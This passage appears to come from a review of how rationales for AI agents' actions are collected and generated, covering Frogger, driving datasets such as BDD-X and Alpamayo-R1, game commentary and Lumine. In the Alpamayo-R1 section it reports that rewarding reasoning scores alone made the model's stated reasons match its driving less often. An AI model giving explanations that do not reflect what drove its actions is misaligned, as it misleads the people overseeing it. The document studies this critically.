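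The researchers did not train the network on these pairs directly. They sorted them into clusters of similar reasons and used the clusters to write a grammar with Tracery, a tool for generating stories from rules. The grammar chose a sentence by looking at three things:

$$(s_1, a, s_2)$$

Here $s_1$ is the state of the game before the move, $a$ is the action and $s_2$ is the state afterwards. In an invented example, a rule might apply whenever a car is next to the frog and the frog moves away from it, and produce one of several sentences about avoiding the car. The grammar supplied a sentence for every triple $(s_1, a, s_2)$ in the game, and the network was trained on these sentences. The players' speech therefore influenced the network only through rules that the researchers had written.

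The network was an encoder-decoder, a design developed mainly for translating between languages. Here it translated the string of symbols describing the game into a rationale. The researchers set aside 20 per cent of the triples under each rule for testing. They duplicated the remaining triples until every rule had 1,000 examples, then blanked out 30 per cent of the map rows in each state to discourage the network from memorising exact boards.

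To score a generated sentence, the researchers compared it with every sentence the grammar could produce, using BLEU, a measure from translation research of how much the wording overlaps. The sentence counted as correct if its closest match came from the same rule as the test example, and as wrong if no match scored above 0.7. They repeated the test on three maps with different densities of cars and logs.

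| Map | Network | Always using the most common rule | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% filled | 77.7% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 50% filled | 68.7% | 20.4% | 0% |
| 75% filled | 80.0% | 17.8% | 0% |

These differences are large, but the task was unusually regular. Fixed rules linked each situation to its type of sentence, and the network had 1,000 examples of every rule. Ehsan and colleagues say that one can see the network's role as "learning to reproduce this grammar". A high score means that it recovered those rules from the examples. That is an achievement, since it had to pick out the relevant cars and logs from a long string of symbols. But the score doesn't establish that a player would have given the same reason, or that the network could learn from ordinary speech, which is much less regular.

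A network could score well on one Frogger map and badly on another, even though the game's rules were the same. According to the paper's text, the network trained on the emptiest map got 12.4 per cent right on the half-filled map and 15.9 per cent on the fullest. Always using the most common rule would have done better on both. The researchers thought its training had included too few obstacles for it to learn to describe them. Networks trained on the two fuller maps scored 45.3 and 44.2 per cent on the emptiest map, and 67.4 and 73.2 per cent on each other's. The paper's table labels the training and test maps the other way round, so it is not certain which direction of transfer failed.

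The group also ran a user study, which Ehsan and Riedl summarise in their 2020 retrospective. Fifty-three participants watched videos of three agents that explained themselves in different styles, then ranked the agents by how satisfying their explanations were. The agent with generated rationales came first. The researchers later used participants' comments about what had satisfied them, such as whether the explanation sounded human, to help design their rating scales.

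Quartz's *This AI translates its internal monologue for humans to understand* quotes one of the generated sentences: "Looking forward to a hopping spot to jump to catch my breath". Mark Riedl, who led the project, told Quartz that the system predicts how people would describe its situation and that it would need new training for any other task.

New training would have required a new grammar, and by 2018 the group said that writing one took a lot of human effort. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same general approach, generating its sentences from a simulator's internal state without human labelling. Ehsan and colleagues instead set out to collect enough real speech to do without a grammar.

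### Collecting reasons one hop at a time

They built a modified version of Frogger that ran the whole collection process, which Ehsan and colleagues describe in the 2019 paper. A session went as follows:

1. A guided tutorial taught the player how to play, how to give explanations and how to edit them.
2. The player made one move, and the game paused for 10 seconds.
3. The microphone switched on automatically and the game asked the player to explain the move. Players could take more or less than the 10 seconds.
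4. Speech-recognition software turned the answer into text almost immediately, and the player could correct it.
5. If the player repeated a move for the same reason, a "redo" button copied the previous explanation.
6. When the game was over, the player stepped through all the moves, watched a replay of each and made any last corrections to its explanation.

The pause lets the software match the player's words to an action, because each recording starts after one move and ends before the next. In 2017 players had to do this matching later from a transcript. During the final review, players can read each reason knowing what happened next. This makes errors easier to spot, but it also lets players edit their reasons, and an edited reason may describe a better plan than the one they had.

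Pausing also changes the game. In normal Frogger the cars keep coming while the player decides, but here the player got a break after every hop and could use it to plan the next one. Players also had to justify every move, not just think aloud. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a review of the field, lists these interruptions among the method's possible limitations. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits games with natural stopping points and that they had not found a way to collect reasons during continuous action without being too intrusive.

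The "redo" button, which reuses a player's previous reason, came out of a trial with 14 players, who often repeated a move and had nothing new to say about it. The button makes the task less tedious but the data slightly less accurate. If a player hops forward because the road is clear, then hops forward again and presses the button, the second row gets a reason the player gave about a slightly different arrangement of cars. Ehsan and colleagues don't report how many rows came from the button, so the number of separately spoken reasons is unknown.

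Sixty people took part through TurkPrime, a service for running studies with crowd workers. They produced over 2,000 pairs and spent about 36 minutes each, including the tutorial and review. The corpus therefore took about 36 hours of participants' time, or a little over a minute per pair. The researchers fed the text to the network without cleaning any of it by hand, and they considered the players' own editing crucial to this.

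### From game grid to sentence

The new network had the same general design as the one from 2017, but it learned from the players' words. Software first serialized the game, writing the two-dimensional board as a single row of symbols. Each symbol represented the contents of one grid square, such as a car or a log. The software then added the frog's position, the latest action and the number of lives left. The network was trained to turn this input, $X = x_1, \dots, x_n$, into a sequence of words, $Y = y_1, \dots, y_m$.

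The encoder goes through the input symbol by symbol and keeps a running summary of it, which in this network was a list of 256 numbers. The decoder then writes the sentence one word at a time. Networks of this kind generally assign a probability to a whole sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, X)$$

Each word the decoder writes depends on the input and on the words before it. An attention mechanism lets the decoder give more weight to some parts of the input for each word, so a nearby car can count for more than an empty square across the board. Training adjusts the network to make the sentences that players spoke more probable. The decoder had a vocabulary of 1,104 words, and training went through the corpus 100 times.

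The researchers trained two versions. The focused-view version received only the 7 by 7 block of squares around the frog, because their Q-learning agent had played well with that much information. The complete-view version received the whole board. During its training, each square had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a dummy value, to stop the network from relying on coincidental patterns and make it use every part of the screen.

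Suppose the frog has one car to its left and another ahead, and the player moves right. The software writes out the 49 squares around the frog, including the symbols for the two cars, and adds the position, the action and the lives left. The encoder takes this string as input. The decoder then generates an explanation one word at a time, starting with "I", based on what players tended to say when they moved aside from nearby cars. Ehsan and colleagues published two explanations for a move to the right. The focused-view explanation mentions cars to the left and in front, and ends "so I needed to move to the right to avoid them". The complete-view explanation begins "I moved right to be more centered" and adds that this leaves more time to react to cars from either side. The paper doesn't show the board for this move, so the arrangement of cars described here is inferred from the focused-view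 explanation.

The network receives the situation and the action, but no Q values or other information about how the agent ranked its options. Two agents with completely different policies would therefore give it the same input whenever they made the same move in the same position. Ehsan and colleagues present this as a strength, since the method works with any agent whose states and actions can be written out. But it also means the generated sentence can't reflect anything particular to the agent's policy.

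The published sentences for the other three moves show how the two versions differ, and how some errors got through.

| Action | Focused view | Complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Up | The path ahead was clear, so it was safe to go forward | The player moved forward "making sure that the truck won't hit me" |
| Left | The move makes it possible to jump onto the next log | The logs won't arrive in time, and the player will jump off if "the law" drifts too far right |
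| Down | Moving back keeps the player from falling off | The middle log was late, and the player must check "that the laws are aligned" before jumping |

"Law" is almost certainly a speech-recognition error for "log". This kind of decoder can only write words in its vocabulary, so "law" must have been in the training transcripts, and at least one player must have left it there despite two chances to correct it. It appears in two of the four complete-view examples that the researchers chose to print, which suggests the error was not rare. Player editing evidently caught less than they had hoped. Search and replace would probably have fixed this error in a few minutes, though less obvious ones would be harder to find.

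### How 128 people rated five moves

To test whether the sentences were plausible, the researchers showed them to 128 people in two equal groups. Everyone watched five short videos, each showing one Frogger move with three rationales for it. One rationale came from the network, and each group saw output from only one version of the network. Another was a random rationale from the corpus. The third was the best human rationale for that move, which three researchers had picked independently and then discussed until they agreed.

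Participants rated their agreement with four statements about each rationale on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements were that the rationale made them confident in the character's ability, looked as if a human had made it, adequately justified the action, and helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did. They also had to explain their ratings in their own words.

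Both versions of the network scored higher than the random rationales on all four scales (b = 1.90, p < .001). The best human rationales scored higher than the network's, and the difference was statistically significant. A Georgia Tech news release called the network "a close second" to people, and the 2018 paper also describes the network's rationales as close to the human ones.

The complete-view sentences received higher ratings than the focused-view ones. But different people had rated the two versions, and in 2018 Ehsan and colleagues cautioned that the comparison could not prove one better. People also gave the human rationales lower ratings when these appeared next to complete-view sentences. Participants were probably judging each of the three rationales on the screen against the others rather than on its own.

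The random rationale is a weak baseline. It could be about traffic when the frog is on the river, or about jumping forward when the frog has just moved back. Ehsan and colleagues admit that the baseline is low and say that beating it shows the generated sentences are "not nonsensical". A harder test would have compared the network with a method that finds a similar situation in the corpus and reuses a player's explanation of it. With over 2,000 pairs available, this would have been simple, and it would have shown whether the network improved on a lookup.

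The rated moves are more of a problem. Although the 2018 paper's title refers to rationales for game-playing agents and the news release describes spectators watching the AI agent play, the 2019 paper reports that the moves came from human players. The network therefore explained the same kind of behaviour it had learned from. This matters because the group had written in 2017 that conventional learning algorithms "do not learn to play Frogger like human players". An agent may hop back and forth on a log for no reason a person would have, and the study doesn't show what the network would write about that or whether anyone would believe it.

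The network may have trained on those human moves, because the best human rationale for each move came from the corpus and the paper reports no moves held out for testing. If so, some of its success could come from memorization.

There were also only five of them, two up and one in each other direction, spread over the road, the river and the area between. Ehsan and colleagues set this limit because participants in a 12-person trial tired noticeably beyond five. Even with the limit, the study took about 49 minutes. It produced 7,680 ratings, but these cover just ten generated sentences, five from each version. The ratings can reliably show how people react to those ten sentences, but they are much weaker evidence about the thousands of others the network could write.

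The written comments are in some ways more useful than the scores. Participants liked rationales that described the surroundings correctly and showed some planning, and disliked those that were "just stating the obvious". One participant had very low confidence in both the random and the focused-view rationales because they contained "major mischaracterizations of the environment", such as referring to an object that wasn't there.

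Participants disagreed about what makes a rationale seem human. Some thought a clear, correct sentence must come from a person because a computer wouldn't understand the situation. Others took mistakes as a sign of a human author, and one wrote that rationales with typos seemed "even more likely to have been generated by a human". These participants could have rated a sentence about "the law" drifting off the screen as more human-like because of its error. Human-likeness ratings are therefore a doubtful measure of quality, at least for a network trained on uncorrected speech-recognition transcripts.

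The quotations also call for a little caution, because one participant's comment differs between the 2018 and 2019 papers. In both, the participant praises a complete-view rationale as clearly the best justification for the frog's move. In the 2018 paper, the participant also dismisses both the random and the best human rationale as irrelevant to the situation, but in the 2019 paper, only the random one. Neither paper explains the change.

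### Why people preferred the longer reasons

A second study compared the two versions directly by showing 65 new people the same five moves, each with a focused-view and a complete-view rationale. Participants said which style gave them more confidence in the agent. They also said which style they would want from an imagined companion robot that had made a mistake, or had done something unexpected but not wrong.

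| Question | Preferred focused view | Preferred complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the agent | 15 | 48 |
| Explaining a mistake | 17 | 46 |
| Explaining unexpected behaviour | 18 | 45 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The answers to each question add up to 63, and Ehsan and colleagues don't say what happened to the other two participants. Georgia Tech's news release gives the margin as three to one, which fits the confidence question but is rounded up for the other two questions.

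Every participant named the level of detail and clarity as the main difference. One, who did not know how the network worked, wrote that the complete-view rationale took into account "the entire picture". Ehsan and colleagues see this as confirmation that their design worked as intended, and the comments support them. Participants thought the complete-view agent was planning ahead, while the focused-view agent seemed to be reacting to the next move. A minority preferred the shorter reasons, partly because a mistake might be easier to find one step at a time.

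The cause of the preference is less clear. The complete-view network had access to more of the board, but it also trained on noisy input. Its published sentences are also mostly longer than the focused-view network's, and people may have preferred longer explanations. The study could not test this because it had no short complete-view sentences or long focused-view ones.

The preference is also awkward for anyone who wants an accurate account of the agent. In 2020 Ehsan and Riedl wrote that the focused view "accurately reflects what the agent is considering", because both work from the same 7 by 7 window. They expected the complete view to "use state information that the algorithm is not considering". The Q-learning agent never saw the far side of the board, so a sentence about logs on their way from there can't describe why it moved. By roughly three to one, people had more confidence in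 the version that could draw on information the agent didn't have. (The focused view isn't faithful either, since it only shares the agent's input and not its reasoning.)

Some participants intended to rely on that information. One wanted to know what the agent was planning to "catch mistakes earlier before it makes them". Another preferred the complete-view robot after a failure because "I could then fix a problem within that reasoning". But the robot's explanation is a prediction of what a Frogger player might have said, not a description of the robot's own reasoning, so the robot could keep making the same mistake even after someone carefully corrected the reason it gave.

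Later work gives more reason to doubt that confidence is a good measure of an explanation. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes an experiment with three robots that crossed a field of lava and rolling boulders. The robots behaved identically but explained themselves differently, and one only displayed its Q values, without labels. People with a background in AI found this robot the hardest to understand but still considered it more intelligent. People without that background also took the incomprehensible numbers as a sign of intelligence. The researchers expected neither result. Although the Q values did come from the agent's calculation, participants' trust had little to do with understanding them.

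Neither of the Frogger studies included an agent that gave no reasons, so they don't show that a rationale is better than none. Other studies have tested this, with mixed results. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues, 2022), two simulated robots played a board game, one explaining its moves and the other only announcing them. Participants found the explaining robot livelier and more human-like, but no more competent or intelligent. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of their understanding and trust. That study covered visual explanations of AI decisions, not explanations of an agent's moves, so the two results don't directly conflict.

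In 2017 Ehsan and colleagues proposed an experiment that would have helped here. They would add increasing numbers of errors to the rationales to see how inaccurate these could become before people's trust suffered. Neither the 2018 nor the 2019 paper reports such a test. The researchers also didn't ask participants to predict what the agent would do next, a simple way to check whether the rationales had taught them anything true about it.

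## Driving and video games: reasons written by crowd workers and experts

Frogger players could explain their own moves because the game paused after each one. Drivers can't pause traffic, so researchers first showed recordings of driving to people who had not been in the car and asked them why the driver had probably acted that way. Later projects used drivers who talked while driving, annotators who followed strict rules about what counts as a cause, and experienced gamers who wrote down another player's thoughts.

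### BDD-X: crowd workers as driving instructors

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation dataset, or BDD-X. It uses an existing collection of dashcam videos of human driving, each about 40 seconds long. Most show city streets, by day and night and in all kinds of weather.

The annotators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They had to know US driving rules and pass a qualification test. Each worker imagined being a driving instructor, watched a video and described what the driver was doing and why, especially when the car's behaviour changed. Workers also marked when each action began and ended, and could pause the video or move backward and forward through it.

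The form had one box for the action and another for the reason. In one example, the first box contains "The car is moving into the left lane" and the second "because the school bus in front of it is stopping". Early trials showed that workers understood the task better with two boxes. The separation also allows a model's descriptions and reasons to be scored separately.

The finished dataset covers 6,984 videos and more than 77 hours of driving. It has over 26,000 actions, each with a description and a reason, or about one reason for every 11 seconds of video. The Frogger corpus had a little over 2,000 reasons. The reasons in the driving dataset use a wider vocabulary than the descriptions, 1,668 words against 906 in the training set, but a few causes dominate, and the three most common words are "traffic", "light" and "red".

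Kim and colleagues had two workers annotate each of 998 videos to check how far annotators agreed. In 72 per cent of the videos, the two workers' action counts differed by less than three. That is a loose standard, since a typical video contains only three or four actions. The researchers also used CIDEr, an image-captioning measure that gives more weight to unusual words, to compare the wording of the reasons. Where the two workers had marked roughly the same stretch of video, their reasons scored 97, compared with 28 for randomly chosen reasons.

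A stricter test used 165 clips for which both workers had written exactly the same description, such as "the car slows down". Their reasons scored 201 for agreement, while a reason taken from a different video with the same description scored 137. Much of the agreement therefore comes from general knowledge of why cars slow down, although watching the particular clip clearly increases it. Neither score measures whether the workers were right about the driver, because two people who lack the same information can easily make the same wrong guess.

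### One clip and the driver's missing reason

In one BDD-X clip, the car slows to a stop next to a line of parked cars. The annotator explains that there is nowhere to park and that another car ahead is also double-parked. Kim and colleagues give this as an example of an explanation that requires complex reasoning. It is a sensible guess about why the car stopped.

The annotator's explanation, however, assumes that the driver wanted to park. She might have stopped to collect a friend, let a passenger out, check an address or answer a phone call. The road ahead could look the same in all of these cases, and a camera pointing at the road doesn't record the passenger or the phone. The annotator also mentions the second double-parked car, but the driver may not have noticed it or cared about it.

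The reason is clearer in many other clips. If the light turns red and the car stops, the light is very probably the reason. Turns are somewhere in between. Kim and colleagues say that a sign telling drivers to turn right explains why a driver turned right, even without access to the driver's thoughts. The sign may explain why she had to turn there, but not why she was on that road, and she would have turned anyway if her destination was to the right.

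The researchers acknowledged that their data are post-hoc rationalizations by observers, which reflect the typical causes of human driving. They thought it would be hard, "if at all possible", to get drivers to justify all their actions, and suggested recording where drivers look as a future improvement. Eye movements would at least help determine whether the driver had noticed the other double-parked car.

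### Connecting the explanation to the driving network

The Frogger network had no information about how the agent chose its moves. Kim and colleagues tried to fix this by connecting the network that writes explanations to the network that drives. They call an explanation introspective if it draws on the driving system's internal state, and a rationalization if it only justifies what the system did.

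Their driving network, the controller, learned from human drivers to predict a car's acceleration and change of course. It divides the camera image into a grid of 240 regions and gives each region an attention weight. If $x_{t,i}$ is the list of numbers that describes region $i$ at time $t$, and $\alpha^c_{t,i}$ is its weight, the controller works from the weighted sum

$$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{240} \alpha^c_{t,i}\, x_{t,i}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{240} \alpha^c_{t,i} = 1$$

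A region with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to this sum, so it can hardly affect the driving. A region with a high weight may or may not have affected it. In earlier work, two of the researchers filtered out high-weight regions that made no difference to the output, but here they left that step for future work.

A second network then writes a description and a reason. The researchers compared three versions of it, all of which also receive the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course:

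- With strong alignment, the writing network has no attention of its own and works directly from the controller's weighted sums.
- With weak alignment, it has its own attention weights, but training penalises it for departing from the controller's.
- With no alignment, it has its own weights and no penalty. This is the rationalization version.

The penalty for weak alignment is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

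$$\mathcal{L}_a = \lambda_a \sum_t \sum_i \alpha^c_{t,i}\left(\log \alpha^c_{t,i} - \log \alpha^j_{t,i}\right)$$

Here $\alpha^j_{t,i}$ is the writing network's weight for the same region, and $\lambda_a$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the two sets of weights are identical and becomes large when the writing network gives little weight to a region that the controller weighted heavily.

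In one clip, the controller put weight on the vehicle in front. The aligned versions generated the explanation that the car in front was moving slowly. The version without alignment put no weight on that vehicle, and its explanation was that the car was turning right.

The researchers scored the sentences automatically against the crowd workers' reasons. Three human judges also rated the output for each of 250 clips, and a sentence counted as correct if at least two of them rated it correct.

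| Version | CIDEr score of reasons | Reasons judged correct | Descriptions judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 62.0 | 64.0% | 92.8% |
| Strong alignment | 66.1 | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Weak alignment | 69.5 | 66.0% | 93.5% |

All three versions described what the car was doing much better than they explained why. The benefit of alignment is less clear. Weak alignment beat no alignment by two percentage points, or five of the 250 clips, and strong alignment did slightly worse than none. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller may attend to places where something important could have been, such as a corner without a stop sign, and that this confuses a network that has to generate text from the same attention weights.

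The more basic problem is that none of these scores measures how faithful the explanations are to the controller. The crowd workers explained why a human driver had acted, and the controller is a different system that learned to imitate such drivers. A better match with the workers' sentences means that the explanations sound more like a human observer's. The researchers acknowledge that it is "currently impossible" to get human explanations of the controller's reasoning. Alignment makes it more likely that the words and the driving depend on the same parts of the picture, which is an improvement on Frogger, but an explanation can mention the right car and still give the wrong reason for the controller's action.

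Concentrating the controller's attention on fewer regions generally improved the written reasons, but it also made the driving slightly worse at the setting the judges saw, where the average error in predicted acceleration rose from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared.

Other groups have since extended the data. According to the review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), BDD-OIA took complicated scenes from BDD-X and added explanations of which objects influence each decision. Naming an object makes a reason easier to check against the video, but it doesn't help when the cause isn't in the video, as may be true of the car beside the parked ones.

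### LINGO-1: commentary from the driver's seat

A driver who talks while driving can say that she is stopping for a friend. In September 2023 the London company Wayve announced LINGO-1, a model that comments on driving and answers questions about it. Wayve trained it on recordings of expert drivers "commentating as they drive", whereas the BDD-X annotations were written afterward.

The Decoder reports that drivers collected images, speech and driving actions together as they drove around London, and that Wayve's model, LINGO-1, was trained only on data from London and elsewhere in the UK. Wayve said that LINGO-1 had reached 60 per cent of the accuracy of human drivers, more than double its performance in its first tests. These statements don't include the number of drivers, the hours of speech or the instructions the drivers received, which matter because a request for explanations may have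 changed how the drivers behaved. The 60 per cent figure is also hard to interpret without knowing which questions the model was tested on.

Fortune (2023) described the aim as a system that can explain to drivers how Wayve's AI is "thinking". The training data can't quite deliver that, since it consists of human drivers' words about human driving. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Wayve unveils AI model Lingo-1 open-loop driving commentator* has a more precise description in its title. "Open-loop" means that the model's output doesn't control the car. If someone asks LINGO-1 "Why did you slow down?", the "you" is misleading because the model that answers is not the one that drives. Wayve describes a use for such questions that is, at least in part, more modest. The answers let its engineers check how well the model understands the scene.

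More detail is public about a related dataset, *LingoQA*, by Marcu, Chen and colleagues, including Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall. It contains 28,000 short driving scenarios with 419,000 annotations, for testing models that answer questions about video. People answered 96.6 per cent of the questions truthfully, while GPT-4V, then one of the strongest models, managed 59.6 per cent. But a truthful answer about a scene need not give the driver's reason for acting.

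Wayve's next model, LINGO-2, uses one language model to produce both the car's planned path and the commentary, according to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*. This removes the most obvious gap in LINGO-1, the separation between driving and commentary. The stated reason for a path could still differ from the actual one.

### Alpamayo-R1: keeping hindsight out of the labels

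NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that writes a short reason before it plans the car's path for about the next 6.4 seconds.

 The paper also sets out a procedure for labelling the causes of driving decisions, which the NVIDIA team designed around three faults it found in existing datasets:

- Some explanations are vague. They say the driver should be cautious but don't name a decision.
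- Some are superficial. They mention sunny weather or a wide road, which has little to do with what the car did.
- Some use hindsight, because the annotator has watched the whole clip and cites something that had not happened yet.

Workers can easily commit the last fault with an interface like BDD-X's, which let them move freely through the video. Suppose a car slows down and a pedestrian steps out from behind a van three seconds later. A worker who has seen the whole clip may write that the car slowed for the pedestrian, although she was not yet visible. A model trained on this example has to explain an action with information missing from its input.

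The NVIDIA procedure for human annotators works like this:

1. Software selects 20-second clips that contain a clear decision, such as braking for a vehicle ahead or moving over to avoid an obstacle.
2. The team marks a keyframe, the moment just before the decision takes effect. This is usually half a second before the car starts to change its behaviour. For a red light, it is either that moment or the moment when the light changes, whichever comes later.
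3. An annotator looks at the two seconds before the keyframe and lists anything that might influence the decision, such as a cyclist, a traffic light or a narrowing lane.
4. The annotator then looks at the next six seconds, discards the clip if the driving is illegal or unsafe, and picks the first decision from a fixed list. The list has seven decisions about speed and eight about sideways movement.
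5. The annotator writes a reason that uses only the causes from step 3, along with the route or traffic rules where they apply.

A second annotator checks every label, and experienced auditors check 10 to 20 per cent again. Annotators prefer immediate causes to background ones. If a car is third in the queue at a red light, the reason for stopping is the car in front. If none of the listed causes explains the decision, the annotator marks it "UNOBSERVED" and briefly says why. BDD-X workers had to fill in the second box regardless of what they knew, whereas the NVIDIA rules would let someone labelling the stop beside the parked cars say that the cause isn't visible.

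These rules make the reasons more disciplined, but they don't recover what the driver was thinking. She didn't necessarily decide to brake half a second before braking, and a two-second window would leave out a warning sign she passed ten seconds earlier. The window does match the two seconds of history that Alpamayo-R1 receives, so the model could in principle have derived the reasons from its own input.

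People also wrote only a small part of the data. The full dataset, Chain of Causation, has 700,000 video segments, and the team considers it essential that people verify the labels for about a tenth of them. Models such as GPT-5 label the rest, with instructions to take causes from the first two seconds and use the later video only to identify the decision. On the team's own test, these structured reasons scored 132.8 per cent higher for cause and effect than free-form ones. GPT-5 was the judge in that test and agreed with human evaluators 92 per cent of the time, but a model may still overlook the kinds of mistake it makes as a labeller.

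Training on the reasons improved the driving in some tests. In one, the model proposed six paths, and the researchers measured how far the closest was from the human driver's path. On difficult scenes the average distance was 0.994 metres for a model trained on paths alone, 0.928 metres for one that also named its basic manoeuvres, and 0.868 metres for one trained on full reasons. The difference between the last two suggests that stating the cause of an action helps more than only naming the action.

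The results are less clear when the model drives in simulation. Across 75 difficult scenarios, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17 to 11 per cent. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 per cent, which the paper's abstract reports as a 25 per cent reduction. That one-point difference amounts to less than one scenario out of 75 and is smaller than the margins of error.

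The most instructive result comes from a later stage of training, in which the team gave the model rewards for its output. One reward was for reasons that a second model judged to be close to the dataset's label. Another was for naming an action in the reason that matched the planned path.

| Training | Reasoning score (0 to 5) | Consistency of reason and path | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
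| Labelled examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| With a reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| With rewards for reasoning and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |

When the team rewarded only the reasoning, the judge's scores for the model's reasons rose by almost half, but the reasons matched its driving less often than before. Someone who read only the text would have thought the model had become easier to understand. Adding the second reward corrected the mismatch and also improved the model's paths. But the consistency check covers only the action. If the model writes that it will slow down for a cyclist and then slows down, it passes, even if the cyclist didn't influence its decision.

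### What chess and StarCraft commentators talk about

Experts have long commented on games, and their commentary might be a ready source of reasons. Two studies from 2018 examined what it contains.

In *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games from Large-Scale Social Forum Data*, Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues (2018) collected about 298,000 pairs of chess moves and comments from 11,000 games on an online forum. Some comments give the plan or rationale behind a move, but others only describe the move, judge its quality, compare it with alternatives, or discuss the state of the game or chess in general. The researchers trained models to write comments and asked people to rate a sample of them. People rated these comments about as correct and fluent as human ones, but the sample consisted of direct descriptions of moves, such as a knight taking a pawn, which are much easier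 to write than explanations of what the player hopes to gain.

*How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2018) studied shoutcasters, the professional commentators who explain StarCraft II matches live. The researchers sorted the commentary by the question the shoutcaster was implicitly answering. Shoutcasters mostly described what was happening and what could happen next, and seldom said why a player had done something. They can also see both sides of the match, so they may know that an attack is heading into an ambush when the player who ordered it doesn't. A model trained on their commentary would therefore learn from someone with more information than the person acting.

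Expert commentary is therefore plentiful, but only part of it consists of reasons. Researchers who want a reason at each decision have to ask experts for one and tell them what to leave out.

### Lumine: experts writing in another player's voice

*Lumine* hired experienced Genshin Impact players to write down what the person playing was thinking in 27 recordings of the first act of the main story, which lasts about an hour. The annotators worked through each recording in 10-second clips, with one image every 200 milliseconds and a log of the person's key presses and mouse movements.

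They had to find the moments at which the player made a decision. A moment qualified for any of three reasons:

- The player had several options, for instance at a fork in the road or in a menu.
- Something changed and called for a response, such as the end of a mission or the appearance of an enemy.
- The player's previous plan was finished or no longer fitted the situation.

At each of these moments, the annotator wrote a short first-person inner monologue, which had to sum up what had just happened, interpret the current scene and state the next move. Here is an invented example: "The guard has finished talking and the marker now points to the gate. The bridge is clear, so I'll cross it."

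Other rules kept the monologues from turning into commentary. Annotators had to avoid mechanical descriptions and ignore actions that didn't matter, such as switching characters while running. They did not explain each blow in a fight, and could usually summarize the whole battle as an intention to eliminate the enemies. Each thought had to come before the action it explained and guide the next 5 to 20 seconds of play.

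The result was 15,000 thoughts for 15 hours of play. They average 37 tokens (words or pieces of words) and come about 3.2 seconds apart. One would expect wider gaps if each thought guided at least five seconds of play, so the annotators may have written more often than they were meant to.

These thoughts are after-the-fact annotations, although their first-person style makes them look like think-aloud data. The annotators reviewed footage and described "the player's thought process", and the procedure doesn't pair them with recordings of their own play. An expert has an advantage over a BDD-X worker because she knows what the game's symbols mean and what players usually do next. But that knowledge can also mislead her. A newcomer who wanders past a puzzle may not have recognised it, but the expert almost certainly will, and she may describe a deliberate choice to skip it. She can also see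 the key presses and the rest of the 10-second clip, so she may have inferred the thought from what came afterwards, even though the timing rule places it before the action in the dataset. NVIDIA's two-stage procedure guards against this, at least for causes, but the rules for Lumine don't.

### The effect of adding reasoning to Lumine

Lumine uses its thoughts while it plays, whereas the Frogger sentences had no effect on play. Each new thought takes the place of an instruction and stays in the model's input until the next thought replaces it.

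To measure the benefit, *Lumine* compared agents before and after training on the reasoning data. It divided the first act into five tasks and ran each one three times. It made the comparison both for agents that received only the current image and for agents that also received up to 20 recent images and actions.

| Input to the agent | Successful runs before reasoning data | Successful runs after reasoning data |
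|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 1 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Current image and recent history | 10 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

Agents without the reasoning data often stopped pursuing the mission when they met a puzzle or an enemy. The best agent, which had both reasoning and history, finished the whole act in 56 minutes, compared with an average of 78 minutes for new players and 53 for experts.

These are large improvements, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the written thoughts. Some of the gain could come from the final stage of training, which also added 15 hours of people playing the mission used in the test. This gameplay kept the pauses that the team had filtered out earlier, so that the agent could learn when to wait. Training an agent on the same 15 hours without the thoughts would have separated the two effects, but none of the four agents compared was trained this way. With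 only 15 runs per agent, the difference between 10 and 14 successes is also less certain than the one between 1 and 8.

The team also checked the agent's thoughts and found errors in 8.8 per cent of the 593 that the version with history wrote during the first act, compared with 14 per cent for the version without history. The version with history most often described something that wasn't on the screen or misjudged its character's condition. It also sometimes assumed that it had already reached a goal, and based later thoughts on that mistake. In a few cases, its actions didn't follow its reasoning.

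The agent could apply some of what it had learned to new parts of the game. It had no reasoning data from the next two acts but finished them in 4.7 hours, compared with 3.6 for expert players. In one dungeon it recognised a moving stone platform like one from the first act, and wrote that it should wait for the platform before going on. Its thoughts were less reliable with unfamiliar puzzles.

Lumine rarely teleports across the map, even over long distances, and it doesn't restore its characters' health. The team attributes both habits to the 15 hours of reasoning data, because players have little need to do either in the first hour. The data also limits Lumine's vocabulary. When the researchers ran it in a different game, Wuthering Waves, it played the opening missions nearly as quickly as new human players, but it used names from Genshin Impact, calling the monsters "Hilichurls" and a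 girl in the team "Amber".

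## Reasons generated by programs and language models

A program can write reasons for far more actions than paid annotators can, and at little cost. The Frogger grammar was an early example. Later projects translated a planning program's internal state into words or asked a language model to write the reasons.

### A puzzle solver's plans as thoughts

Hu and Clune tested Thought Cloning in BabyAI, a simulated grid of nine rooms with coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. The agent gets a mission in words, such as "put a key next to the blue ball and pick up the green key". It sees only the 7 by 7 block of squares in front of it, and walls and closed doors hide part of that.

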